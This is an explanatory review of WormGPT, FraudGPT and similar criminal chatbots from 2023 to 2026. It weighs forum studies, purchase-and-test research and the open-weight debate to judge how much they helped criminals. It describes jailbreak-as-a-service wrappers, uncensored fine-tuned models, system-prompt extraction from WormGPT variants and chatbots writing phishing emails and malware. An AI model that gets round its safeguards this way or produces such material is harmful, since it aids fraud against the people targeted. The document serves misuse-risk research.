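# How much WormGPT and similar chatbots helped criminals: security industry assessments, 2023–2024

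## What was sold in 2023, and what would count as uplift

WormGPT was a chatbot that its seller advertised on hacking forums in the summer of 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT for people who wanted help with crime. Within weeks, other sellers were offering FraudGPT, DarkBERT, Evil-GPT and other products with similar names. A criminal chatbot here means one whose seller tells criminals it will help with fraud, malware (harmful software) or phishing (using messages and websites that trick people into revealing passwords and other sensitive data). Security companies, journalists and academics then tried to work out whether these products gave criminals anything they did not already have.

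Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to requests, or prompts. Companies such as OpenAI train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also filter the output. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer requests it is trained to refuse. One well-known example, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, a study of criminal forums for the security company Trend Micro, describes OpenAI repeatedly disabling jailbreaks and users writing new ones.

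Companies do not have this control over open-weight models. Anyone can download one, run it on their own machine and alter the parameters it learned in training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of such a model cannot recall the copies and by default does not see what people do with them. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which makes it an "uncensored" model. A few uncensored models are available only through a company's service.

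### WormGPT

In March 2023 the seller, who went by Last, announced that WormGPT was in development on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum. Sales began in June; Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* dates the launch post to 28 June. On 14 July the same seller, now spelling his name Laste, opened a thread on Exploit, a prominent Russian-language crime forum. Press coverage grew that month after the email security company SlashNext published a fake-invoice email it had used the chatbot to write.

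Sancho and Ciancaglini recorded prices of €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private setup. Journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2023), gave a range of €500 to €5,000, which probably leaves out the monthly option. LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* listed monthly prices starting at €60 and reported that the €550 bought a second version open only to yearly subscribers.

Krebs traced Last's old forum accounts to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who agreed to an interview. In 2022 Last had sold a data-stealing program on the same forum. Morais told Krebs that he did 30 to 35 percent of the work on WormGPT and that other coders did the rest. Outpost24's analysts concluded that Last was only the seller. On 15 July Last had written that his developer was thinking of buying the whole project, and a day later a second Telegram channel appeared, whose contact,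 darkstux, charged $90 a month. Last then disowned every outlet except his own threads and called the others resellers or scammers. Both channels shut on the same day in August, so they were probably connected, but in late July a customer could not easily tell which WormGPT was real.

Morais also said that roughly 200 customers had paid. The only outside check on that number is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an academic study of criminal services that run on language models. *Malla* tracked two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and found 84 incoming payments, worth $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The count excludes the first three weeks of sales and any address the researchers did not know about, so it does not refute the claim of 200, but WormGPT was a small business on either figure. The average payment was about $337, which is more than the price of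 a month's access and less than the price of a year's.

WormGPT lasted about six weeks, although some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences. In an article Krebs published on 8 August, Morais said he had blocked subjects such as ransomware and financial crime. He said he was also trying to block business email compromise, a fraud in which someone posing as a manager or supplier emails an employee to get them to send money. Sancho and Ciancaglini date the end of sales to that same day, while Outpost24 dates the announcement of the closure to 9 August. Last blamed the media attention and conceded in his farewell that the product was little more than an unrestricted ChatGPT.

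### The products that followed

Similar products were on sale before WormGPT, which received the most press coverage. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and identified 14 services. The earliest, CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023, priced at ten of the forum's own tokens. The number of listings for these services rose from two to twelve during July and August.

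FraudGPT was the best known of the newcomers. Its seller, CanadianKingpin12, said he had been selling fraud services since 2019. He began advertising the chatbot on Telegram on 22 July. In an early report, the security company Netenrich gave the price as $200 a month or up to $1,700 a year, while Outpost24 found $90 a month and $700 a year. LevelBlue saw both high and low prices on different boards and could not tell whether the difference was due to the marketplaces, the seller's greed or an impostor. CanadianKingpin12 soon added DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, and told buyers that he only passed on access to other people's tools. From 3 August he deleted his adverts for all four.

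The table lists the main rivals. Prices come from Sancho and Ciancaglini except where it names another source.

| Product | First advert | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT | 22 July 2023, Telegram | $90 a month; $200 according to Netenrich |
| DarkBARD | 26 July, Telegram | $100 a month |
| DarkBERT | 26 July, Telegram | $110 a month |
| DarkGPT | Late July, Telegram | $200 for lifetime access |
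| WolfGPT | 28 July, Telegram | $150, according to Lin and colleagues |
| XXXGPT | 29 July, the forum XSS | $90 a month |
| Evil-GPT | 9 August, BreachForums | $10 |

These names don't reliably identify products. DarkBERT is also the name of a legitimate research model, trained on text from the dark web and used to classify pages there. A Hack Forums user had announced a DarkGPT in March, apparently unconnected with the Telegram one, and Lin and colleagues bought access to a DarkGPT that cost $0.78 for 50 messages. It is also unclear which products belong in the category. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, by the security company Sophos, counted eight products besides WormGPT and FraudGPT, including HackBot, which its developer presented as a tool for security researchers.

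### Four things a product could be

A chat window looks much the same whatever produces the answers. The underlying model is the language model that produces them, whatever the seller calls the product. There are four possibilities for the underlying model.

The most ambitious product is a model that the seller has trained for crime. Few criminals could train one from scratch, so in practice this means fine-tuning an existing model, or continuing its training on chosen material such as malware code or fraudulent emails. That takes data, computing power and time. WormGPT's seller, Last, claimed to have done it with GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021 with about six billion parameters. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a reprint of SlashNext's post, repeats his claim that the extra training concentrated on malware, but qualifies it with "allegedly". He kept the training data secret.

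Putting someone else's uncensored open-weight model on a server and charging for access takes much less work. FreedomGPT, which cost $10 for 100 messages, seems to have done this. Its makers said it used a model called Liberty, and Lin and colleagues found that the download link for Liberty led to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a publicly available variant of Meta's Llama 2. Customers of such a service pay to avoid setting up the model themselves.

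A wrapper passes the user's requests to someone else's model, often with a jailbreak added. One forum user who had tried Evil-GPT reported that it needed an OpenAI key, the code that identifies an account when software sends requests to OpenAI. Sancho and Ciancaglini therefore judged it to be a wrapper around ChatGPT. A wrapper can do what the model behind it can do, as long as the jailbreak works and the provider leaves the account open. The seller may save the customer some effort by keeping the jailbreak current, and may offer anonymity by sending requests through someone else's account. Trend Micro later called selling anonymous access to a jailbroken commercial model "jailbreak-as-a-service".

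Finally, there may be no product. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT on websites that promised to email access automatically, but received nothing. Kaspersky's *WormGPT-mimicking phishing scams surface on the Darknet* (2023) describes sites that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT, some of which demanded money before a "trial". Adverts, and even payments, are therefore weak evidence that a criminal ended up with a working tool. However, a failed purchase does not prove that the advertised chatbot never existed, because impostors were using WormGPT's name.

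### Uplift

Uplift is what a tool lets a criminal do beyond what the best alternative already allowed. The definition has to include that comparison because researchers and companies use the word in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several of them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute means the help AI could give to people carrying out real-world harm, and OpenAI has used the term for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

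The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have an AI system with a relevant baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to open-weight models with the term "marginal risk", which means the danger such a model adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose.

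The choice of baseline can determine how much uplift is found. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares criminals who use AI with criminals who use little or none. That comparison suits a study of how much AI as a whole adds to cybercrime, but it would overstate WormGPT's uplift, because by June 2023 a potential customer could already open ChatGPT, copy a free jailbreak, download an uncensored model or reuse an old email template. ChatGPT was a practical option even without a jailbreak. It refused when LevelBlue's analyst asked outright for a phishing email, but when he reworded the request, it wrote one that he thought usable.

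Suppose a fraudster sends 20 emails an hour using templates, and 200 using either ChatGPT or a criminal chatbot. The uplift from AI is 180 emails an hour. The criminal chatbot's seller could truthfully advertise a tenfold increase over templates, but the chatbot itself provides no uplift because the fraudster could already send 200 emails an hour with ChatGPT.

Emails per hour measure only volume, and a tool can help in other ways. It may supply skill, so that someone who writes poor English can produce a fluent business letter. The quality of the messages may improve, so that more recipients believe them or fewer filters stop them. Or the cost may fall while the output stays as it was. Murray and colleagues use a related division into volume uplift, efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds) and target uplift (the ability to go after larger or better defended victims). Their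 estimates of harm rest on four quantities, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Skill mainly affects the first of these, because it enables people who could not have mounted the attack before. Volume raises the second, quality raises the third, and more valuable victims raise the fourth.

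Cost is not a term in the product, but it affects who attacks and how often. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), criminals motivated by money are likely to adopt AI if it makes an existing operation substantially cheaper. But the paper cautions that with phishing emails, the saving on writing may be too small to matter compared with the other bottlenecks in an attack. Whether a criminal chatbot is cheap also depends on the baseline. Lin and colleagues found that these chatbots were cheap compared with conventional malware, at $5 to $199 against $399 for one computer worm, but they were all expensive compared with the free version of ChatGPT and a jailbreak from a public website.

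The best alternative also differs from person to person. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a beginner gets only 50 emails an hour from ChatGPT because it keeps refusing his requests. A criminal chatbot that produces 200 would give him an uplift of 150 emails an hour, which might be worth a monthly fee. The fraudster who already gets 200 from ChatGPT would pay the same fee and produce no more emails than before.

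## What researchers saw on criminal forums

Researchers' first evidence about criminal chatbots came from forums, where sellers advertised and customers asked questions and complained. Forum posts show how much interest a product attracts and what its users think of it, but they give little indication of whether the resulting fraud works. Security companies published several studies of forums in 2023 and 2024, and most concluded that criminals had gained little from the chatbots.

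### The first verdicts

In August 2023 Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that generative AI was not disrupting the criminal underground the way it was disrupting legitimate industry. They thought WormGPT was most likely the only custom model on Hack Forums, although they relied on the seller's account of it.

The researchers doubted the four chatbots that CanadianKingpin12 was advertising: FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. WormGPT's developers had needed months to produce one model, so it was unlikely that a single seller had the time and money to produce four. The researchers also found no proof that the products worked. Even for FraudGPT, the best known, they found only adverts and the seller's demonstration videos. They guessed that all four were wrappers around ChatGPT or Google's Bard, run through stolen accounts and a VPN to disguise where the requests came from.

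Cost is a good reason to doubt that the sellers specially trained four models, but a weaker reason to doubt that they ran an uncensored open-weight model on a rented server. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw no meaningful discussion of open-weight models such as Llama and Falcon on the forums, which made wrappers the likelier explanation. But at least one rival product, FreedomGPT, seems to have used a variant of Llama.

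In the same study, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that ChatGPT itself had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, because people no longer needed to know how to code or to write in their victims' language. Criminals had little reason to build their own model when ChatGPT already worked well enough. In April 2023, two months before WormGPT went on sale, GoMailPro, a program that criminals used to send spam, advertised a ChatGPT feature for drafting emails.

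The two claims are compatible, because if ChatGPT had already given criminals most of the help they could get from a chatbot, WormGPT could add little. However, the claim about ChatGPT had weaker support, since it rested on forum members' accounts of what they had made with ChatGPT, and the researchers did not count how many newcomers had taken up crime as a result.

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins, came to a similar conclusion that month. In *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023) wrote that attackers made limited use of AI, mainly for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or money). Mandiant had tracked attackers' use of AI since 2019, so its conclusion did not depend on forums alone, but its analysts knew of WormGPT only from media reports. They also expected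 AI to help attackers with few resources, as ready-made hacking toolkits such as Metasploit had.

In November 2023 Sophos published a study of four forums: Exploit, XSS, Breach Forums and Hack Forums. On two of them it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. Many of the AI posts shared jailbreaks or offered stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale.

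Forum members were often suspicious of WormGPT, FraudGPT and the eight other products that Sophos found. One member of XSS asked whether XXXGPT was just a jailbreak prompt, and another tried the demo and found that it still refused requests. After WormGPT closed, users on Hack Forums and XSS called it a scam. Reviewers were more positive about Evil-GPT, perhaps because it cost only $10 and they did not expect much of it.

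Members also worried about getting caught. One Exploit user thought antivirus software might detect AI-written code more easily. Another suspected that Microsoft was using criminals' prompts to improve its antivirus products, and a Breach Forums user wondered who would be the first person arrested over their ChatGPT queries. Worries about prompts being monitored should have helped sellers of private chatbots, and WormGPT's seller advertised privacy, but Sophos found little enthusiasm for these products.

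Sophos called its work exploratory and cautioned that the posts might not represent criminals in general. It added that there might be livelier discussions in less visible channels, and that criminals could be using AI in attacks without admitting it.

WormGPT's seller, Morais, agreed with the sceptics. While the product was still on sale, he told Krebs on Security that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, apart from its large dataset. He wrote in the closing announcement, quoted by Sophos, that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. He had reason to play the product down, since he was trying to rebrand it as a harmless uncensored chatbot. In late July he was still telling a forum member that malware written with WormGPT was 99 percent sure to get past most antivirus software.

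### Jailbreaks for sale

Trend Micro, which now publishes its research as TrendAI, returned to the subject in May 2024 with *Back to the Hype*. The report said that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models and were instead selling jailbreak-as-a-service, usually built on ChatGPT.

Some sellers, such as those behind EscapeGPT and LoopGPT, were open about selling wrappers around existing models. BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as a new model and published videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. The researchers connected to a web address shown in one video and found only an interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's service. This was much better evidence than they had for FraudGPT, which they still knew only from its adverts. They now listed FraudGPT as a possible scam rather than a probable wrapper.

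Jailbreaks were free, but the researchers gave a reason why criminals would still pay for one. According to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), a report on their conference talk, criminals were reluctant to use ChatGPT directly because OpenAI and Microsoft had shown that the companies could identify state-backed hackers from the hackers' questions and internet addresses. A free jailbreak does not hide the user, so these services may have provided some uplift by lowering the risk of getting caught, even if their answers were no better than ChatGPT's.

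TrendAI explained the slow adoption of AI with three rules. Criminals want to make money with as little effort and risk as possible. They take up a new tool only if it brings a better return than the ones they have. And they prefer gradual changes to radical ones, because anything unfamiliar may expose them. Training a successor to WormGPT would have broken all three rules while jailbreaks still worked. The rules are the researchers' generalisations from experience, and they would explain slow adoption of almost any technology. In the same article, TrendAI forecast that truly disruptive AI attacks would probably take another 12 to 24 months to become widespread, which meant between May 2025 and May 2026.

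Sancho and Ciancaglini published their next update, *Surging Hype*, in July 2024. They began by warning that criminal abuse of generative AI was developing "at a blazing pace", but concluded that they had still not seen any actual criminal models and that most of the adverts were for jailbreak services or outright scams. This was a harsher assessment than in 2023, when they had counted WormGPT as genuine. WormGPT was on sale again in three versions, but they could not tell whether these had anything to do with the original.

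Most of the alarm was about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of real people. The article ended by recommending Trend Micro's own deepfake detector.

### Later forum studies

Sophos returned to the forums about a year after its first study and found little change. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reports fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Only three new criminal chatbots had appeared. One had a broken download link, and a forum member dismissed another as no different from ordinary ChatGPT. The main change was that a few criminals had added AI to their tools for sending spam and sifting through data.

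Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied 163 discussions on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025. They concluded that criminals were still in a stage of "experimental curiosity". Fifty of the discussions named 27 AI products made for crime, but only six of the products came up more than twice. WormGPT still led these products with 13 mentions, nearly two years after it closed, while ChatGPT had 32.

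The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, March 2026), came from researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. This total overstates the interest in AI because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt".

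Two of the researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics a sorting program had identified. A language model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues found that this last group alone would have been misleading, because it made AI coding look far more common than it was in the other samples.

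The researchers' findings on criminal chatbots were close to those of 2023. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Most posts about such products asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code needed an expert to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these chatbots to learn or to build working tools.

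Interest in the products declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By late 2024 this was getting harder, as working jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some members switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model does not change, but these were slower and gave worse answers. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the safeguards on commercial models were deterring beginners, even though determined users could get around them.

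These findings count against the claim that ChatGPT had made cybercrime much easier to take up. Forum members who could already program found AI useful, mostly for ordinary tasks in legitimate jobs and hobby projects. Beginners often could not tell what was wrong with the code it gave them, and ready-made scripts served them better. Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill was never much of an obstacle, because most cybercrime already relied on tools and scripts that someone else had written.

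AI had made more difference to schemes that earn small sums many times over. Members used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising revenue, to write e-books and to keep up conversations in romance scams. One seller charged $1 for a fake nude image. But Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to the spam websites, and some romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

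The study has also passed peer review: the 25th Workshop on the Economics of Information Security accepted *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*.

### What forum posts leave out

All of these studies depend on what criminals choose to write where researchers can read it. Hughes and colleagues could not access invitation-only groups, and they acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. They also say their data offers little direct insight into fraud against companies, which more professional groups seem to commit. This is a serious gap, because business email compromise was one of the main uses that SlashNext and the press attributed to WormGPT.

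Most members of the forums Sophos studied remained sceptical of AI, but the company had evidence that its use was more common elsewhere. Its follow-up mentions that Chinese-language gangs, which befriend people online and then persuade them to invest in fake schemes, often used AI to produce text and images.

Other criminals may read the forums and keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues point out that someone who has found a profitable technique has good reason not to share it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were really changing cybercrime, people would be selling tools, guides and services based on it, and they found almost none. That argument is good for products but weaker for phishing, because a fraudster who writes better emails with an ordinary ChatGPT account has nothing to sell.

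Some people on the forums also claim more than they have done. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers posts up to April 2026, describes sellers using AI as a marketing label. One advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established hacking toolkit, with a connection to Anthropic's model Claude, but the connection mainly made the toolkit more convenient to use. Some posts may not come from criminals, because security companies and governments have analysts who pose as forum members. Dupont and colleagues could not tell how many of the messages in their sample came from these analysts.

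Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and Dupont and colleagues accuse the industry of using fear to sell unnecessary products. The early verdicts from Trend Micro and Sophos are more credible because they played down a threat that the companies could have used in their marketing. Academics have interests and opinions too. One of Dupont's co-authors works for Flare, which supplied their data. Hughes and colleagues are openly critical of the AI industry, although they found, contrary to their expectations, that its safeguards work.

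### "Industrialization" and "don't panic"

In January 2026 Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho seemed to abandon their earlier caution. They wrote in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that criminal use of AI had moved "from experimentation to industrialization" and that the barrier to entry had collapsed. Two months later, Hughes and colleagues summed up their advice to governments, police and industry as "don't panic".

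The two reports largely agree on criminal chatbots. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no criminals running models they had built themselves. Jailbreak-as-a-service still dominated, although a few established sellers had replaced the stream of short-lived brands. Even Xanthorox, whose seller claimed to run his own model, appeared to be using a mainstream one. Ciancaglini and Sancho forecast "incremental" improvement for 2026.

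The reports differ partly because they used different evidence. Ciancaglini and Sancho drew on criminal services, malware samples and known attacks, including some by state-backed hackers. Much of the harm they describe comes from deepfakes, which criminals used to clone voices for fake kidnapping calls and North Korean agents used to get jobs at technology companies under false identities. Few of the people behind such operations are likely to discuss them on an open forum.

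They were also answering different questions. "Industrialization" describes how well organised the suppliers have become, while Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed who commits cybercrime and how they make money from it. A well-organised market can still give its customers little extra help if they could get much the same from ChatGPT.

Ciancaglini and Sancho contradict Hughes and colleagues on the barrier to entry. Ciancaglini and Sancho's best evidence that it has fallen is the price of deepfake tools, some of which are now free. Their evidence on malware is weaker. They describe five programs that use an AI model to generate code during an attack, but one matched a university experiment, another was unfinished, and they doubt that the technique will become common. Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had learned to hack with AI and found no significant evidence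 of any. By the end of 2025, AI had probably made it much easier to fake a face or a voice, but not much easier for a beginner to break into a computer.

Trend Micro's May 2024 forecast that major disruption would be delayed has held up so far. Hughes and colleagues' data ends 19 months later, within the forecast's 12-to-24-month window, and they found no major disruption. By April 2026, Sophos described AI as a prominent topic on the forums and had seen more adverts for people skilled in writing prompts, but only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools. Forum members had also just begun to argue about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws.

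## What buyers and testers found inside the products

SlashNext ran the best-known test of a criminal chatbot, and one of the smallest, in July 2023. It got access to WormGPT through a forum and asked for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. In a post that Security Boulevard reprinted, SlashNext called the result "unsettling" and the email remarkably persuasive. It described only this experiment and did not report giving ChatGPT the same request, so readers could not tell whether WormGPT wrote better fraudulent emails than a free chatbot. SlashNext also quoted a forum member's advice to polish phishing emails with ChatGPT, and ended the post by offering to demonstrate its own product.

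The test did at least establish that WormGPT could write a usable email, which nobody outside the business had shown for FraudGPT.

### Buying the products

Lin and colleagues, at Indiana University, tried to obtain the 14 services they had found on underground markets. They always asked for a free copy first, which two sellers provided, and they bought seven more products. They never obtained the other five, which included WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkBERT, so their tests leave out the most famous names. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when they asked what it could do, and refused to sell. They paid a storefront for WormGPT and received nothing, but the storefront was advertising a "WormGPT v4", so it may have belonged to an impostor.

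The researchers also collected 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. They searched for suspicious descriptions and kept the chatbots that produced usable malicious content at least once in three attempts. The sample therefore cannot show how often such chatbots fail completely.

To find the underlying models, Lin and colleagues read the source code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT and checked XXXGPT's hosting page. For products that ran on the seller's own website, they examined the traffic between the site and their browser. EscapeGPT's traffic included the name GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and a setting for a jailbreak.

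The evidence about which models EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT used was suggestive but incomplete, so the researchers trained a program to recognise a model from its writing and code. They gave it 15,114 answers from six candidate models, and in testing its precision and recall were both 0.87. The program could only choose among those six candidates, but its results matched the other evidence. Most of the services were wrappers around OpenAI's models, as Trend Micro had guessed of similar products in 2023.

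### Code that compiled and exploits that failed

The researchers then gave each product 31 requests taken from the sellers' own adverts, three times each. The table gives the share of all replies to requests for malicious code that contained compilable code, meaning code without errors that would stop it from running at all.

| Product | Underlying model | Price | Replies with code that compiled |
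|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 67% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | Not identified | 10 forum tokens | 29% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | $10 for 100 messages | 21% |
| MakerGPT | Not identified | 10 forum tokens | 11% |
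| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and performance. BadGPT cost almost twice as much as EscapeGPT and did much worse, although both used GPT-3.5. XXXGPT also used GPT-3.5, and only 14 percent of its replies contained any code in the expected format. Jailbreak quality may explain much of this gap, because a wrapper with a poor jailbreak will pass on the model's refusals.

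Good jailbreaks were available for free. EscapeGPT's jailbreak closely resembled one on a public website. The researchers also found 96 public jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5, and compared the code these produced with code from five of the services. On average, each service's code was more similar to the free jailbreaks' code than to its rivals'. In one case, XXXGPT's program matched the free version except for its comments. This comparison was the closest the study came to measuring uplift, but it measured only similarity, and nobody checked whether paying customers got code that worked better.

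Code that compiles may still be useless to criminals. Two security professionals reviewed 30 programs that had compiled and passed VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. They judged 26 to be malicious, with functions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies, and four to be harmless. Programs that passed VirusTotal could still be detected on a real computer, where security software can also watch what a program does once it starts.

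A harder test involved exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular flaw in other software. Lin and colleagues installed VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system with two flaws published in 2022, and collected 50 exploits for those flaws from the nine services. Only 22 compiled, and none of them worked. Five contained code for the right type of attack. Most of the others printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

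This failure was partly due to the requests, which gave little more than a link to the flaw's public description. A skilled user would have supplied more detail. The researchers tried 39 compiled exploits, including some written for a third flaw, on a training website with deliberately weak security, and seven succeeded. The services could reproduce textbook attacks but not adapt them to a real target.

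### WormGPT's takings

Lin and colleagues recorded $28,325 in payments to WormGPT. The total is hard to interpret because the 27 payments in Bitcoin averaged about $990, while the 57 in Ethereum averaged about $27.

The average Bitcoin payment is well above the €550 price of a year's access, so some customers must have paid for something more expensive. Four sales of the €5,000 private setup would account for most of the Bitcoin total. The 57 Ethereum payments totalled only $1,542. The lowest price anyone recorded for WormGPT was €60 a month, and the Ethereum total would have bought about 23 months at that rate, so most of the payments were too small to cover even one month. They may have been instalments, test transfers or payments for something else. The researchers say they checked that the amounts were consistent with the sellers' prices, but that is hard to reconcile with these averages.

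The payments also continued until 12 September, five weeks after WormGPT closed, so a copycat may have received some of them. For these reasons, the 84 payments are a poor guide to the number of customers and do not show whether Morais's claim of 200 is accurate.

### How many products used open-weight models

Lin and colleagues identified the underlying models of seven services and all 198 free chatbots. Of these 205 products, only FreedomGPT and two FlowGPT chatbots used an open-weight model. The two FlowGPT chatbots were built on Pygmalion-13B, a version of Meta's Llama popular for role play. GPT-3.5 was the model behind 174 of the free chatbots.

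The paper lists "uncensored" models as one of the two main techniques behind these products. Three of the four services in the uncensored group used Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, older OpenAI models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Nobody outside OpenAI could download these models.

Three in 205 is probably too low for the market as a whole, since most of the sample came from websites that mainly offered commercial models. Among the services alone, the figure was one in seven. The count omits WormGPT, although its seller said it ran on the open-weight GPT-J. The count also omits anyone who downloaded a model for private use, because the researchers had no product to find.

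### The dispute over open-weight models

These numbers bear on a wider dispute about whether companies should publish the weights (trained parameters) of capable models. Some researchers warn that publishing them could help malicious users, including people who write phishing emails (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023).

The main argument for this view is that developers lose control of a model once people download copies of it. People also commonly remove the safeguards from their copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study published in October 2025, drew on 8,608 online repositories of models altered in this way. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 percent of a set of unsafe requests, and the altered ones complied substantially more often.

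Kapoor and colleagues don't dispute that developers lose control, but they ask how much harm this adds. They propose that any study of misuse should describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily new defences could counter that risk, and the study's own uncertainties. They applied this test to seven earlier studies and judged six incomplete, including a phishing study and Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They point out that an email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

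Applying their test, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could alter the models to depict a chosen victim. They thought the added risk was low for finding software flaws, and noted that it was unclear whether the tools advertised on the dark web used open-weight models. Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations with an interest in the question, including Meta, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which made GPT-J.

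The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* of July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. It called the added risk of cybercrime "unclear" but thought that phishing and other forms of manipulation might gain the most in the near term. The report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, which excluded GPT-J, although NTIA acknowledged that smaller models could catch up with larger ones.

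Evidence of added risk is hard to find if nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded model, because most misuse will leave no record. In May 2026, WYSU (2026) still described the evidence on how people used altered models as anecdotal. A lack of documented harm is therefore less reassuring about open-weight models than about commercial ones, whose providers can search their own records.

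### Later products

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, got access to two Telegram chatbots that different sellers were offering as WormGPT. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025) describes how he got each to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a seller gives the model. The chatbot advertised in February 2025 was a wrapper around Grok, a commercial model from xAI, with a jailbreak in the system prompt.

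The other, advertised in October 2024, had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. The chatbot's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and it gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. Chatbots can be wrong about themselves, but the two together are good evidence that it used Mixtral. Simonovich did not establish whether the seller ran the model on his own server or paid a company for access. This matters for the argument about control, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its customers and cut them off.

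The seller of Xanthorox charged $300 a month and claimed to run it as a private model on their own machines. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, found that it could write malicious code that criminals could use as it was or build on. Ciancaglini and Sancho later concluded that Xanthorox was probably a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, and more powerful than any uncensored model a criminal could download.

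In February 2026, Google's investigators found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and the company disabled the accounts involved. This meant that customers who had paid for privacy had been sending at least some of their prompts to Google.

Security companies disagreed about KawaiiGPT, a free program that appeared in 2025. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described it and a product called WormGPT 4 as "purpose-built models". Ciancaglini and Sancho identified KawaiiGPT as a wrapper around DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. Their account is more convincing because it names the underlying models. DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 are available as open weights, but KawaiiGPT used them through online services, so the providers could have blocked it.

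The companies also disagreed about how useful these products were. According to Unit 42, AI lets unskilled attackers launch campaigns that are "qualitatively superior to past attacks". Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that KawaiiGPT offered more than basic chatbot functions. Rapid7 thought KawaiiGPT's main effect was to make AI-assisted crime seem easy and safe to beginners.

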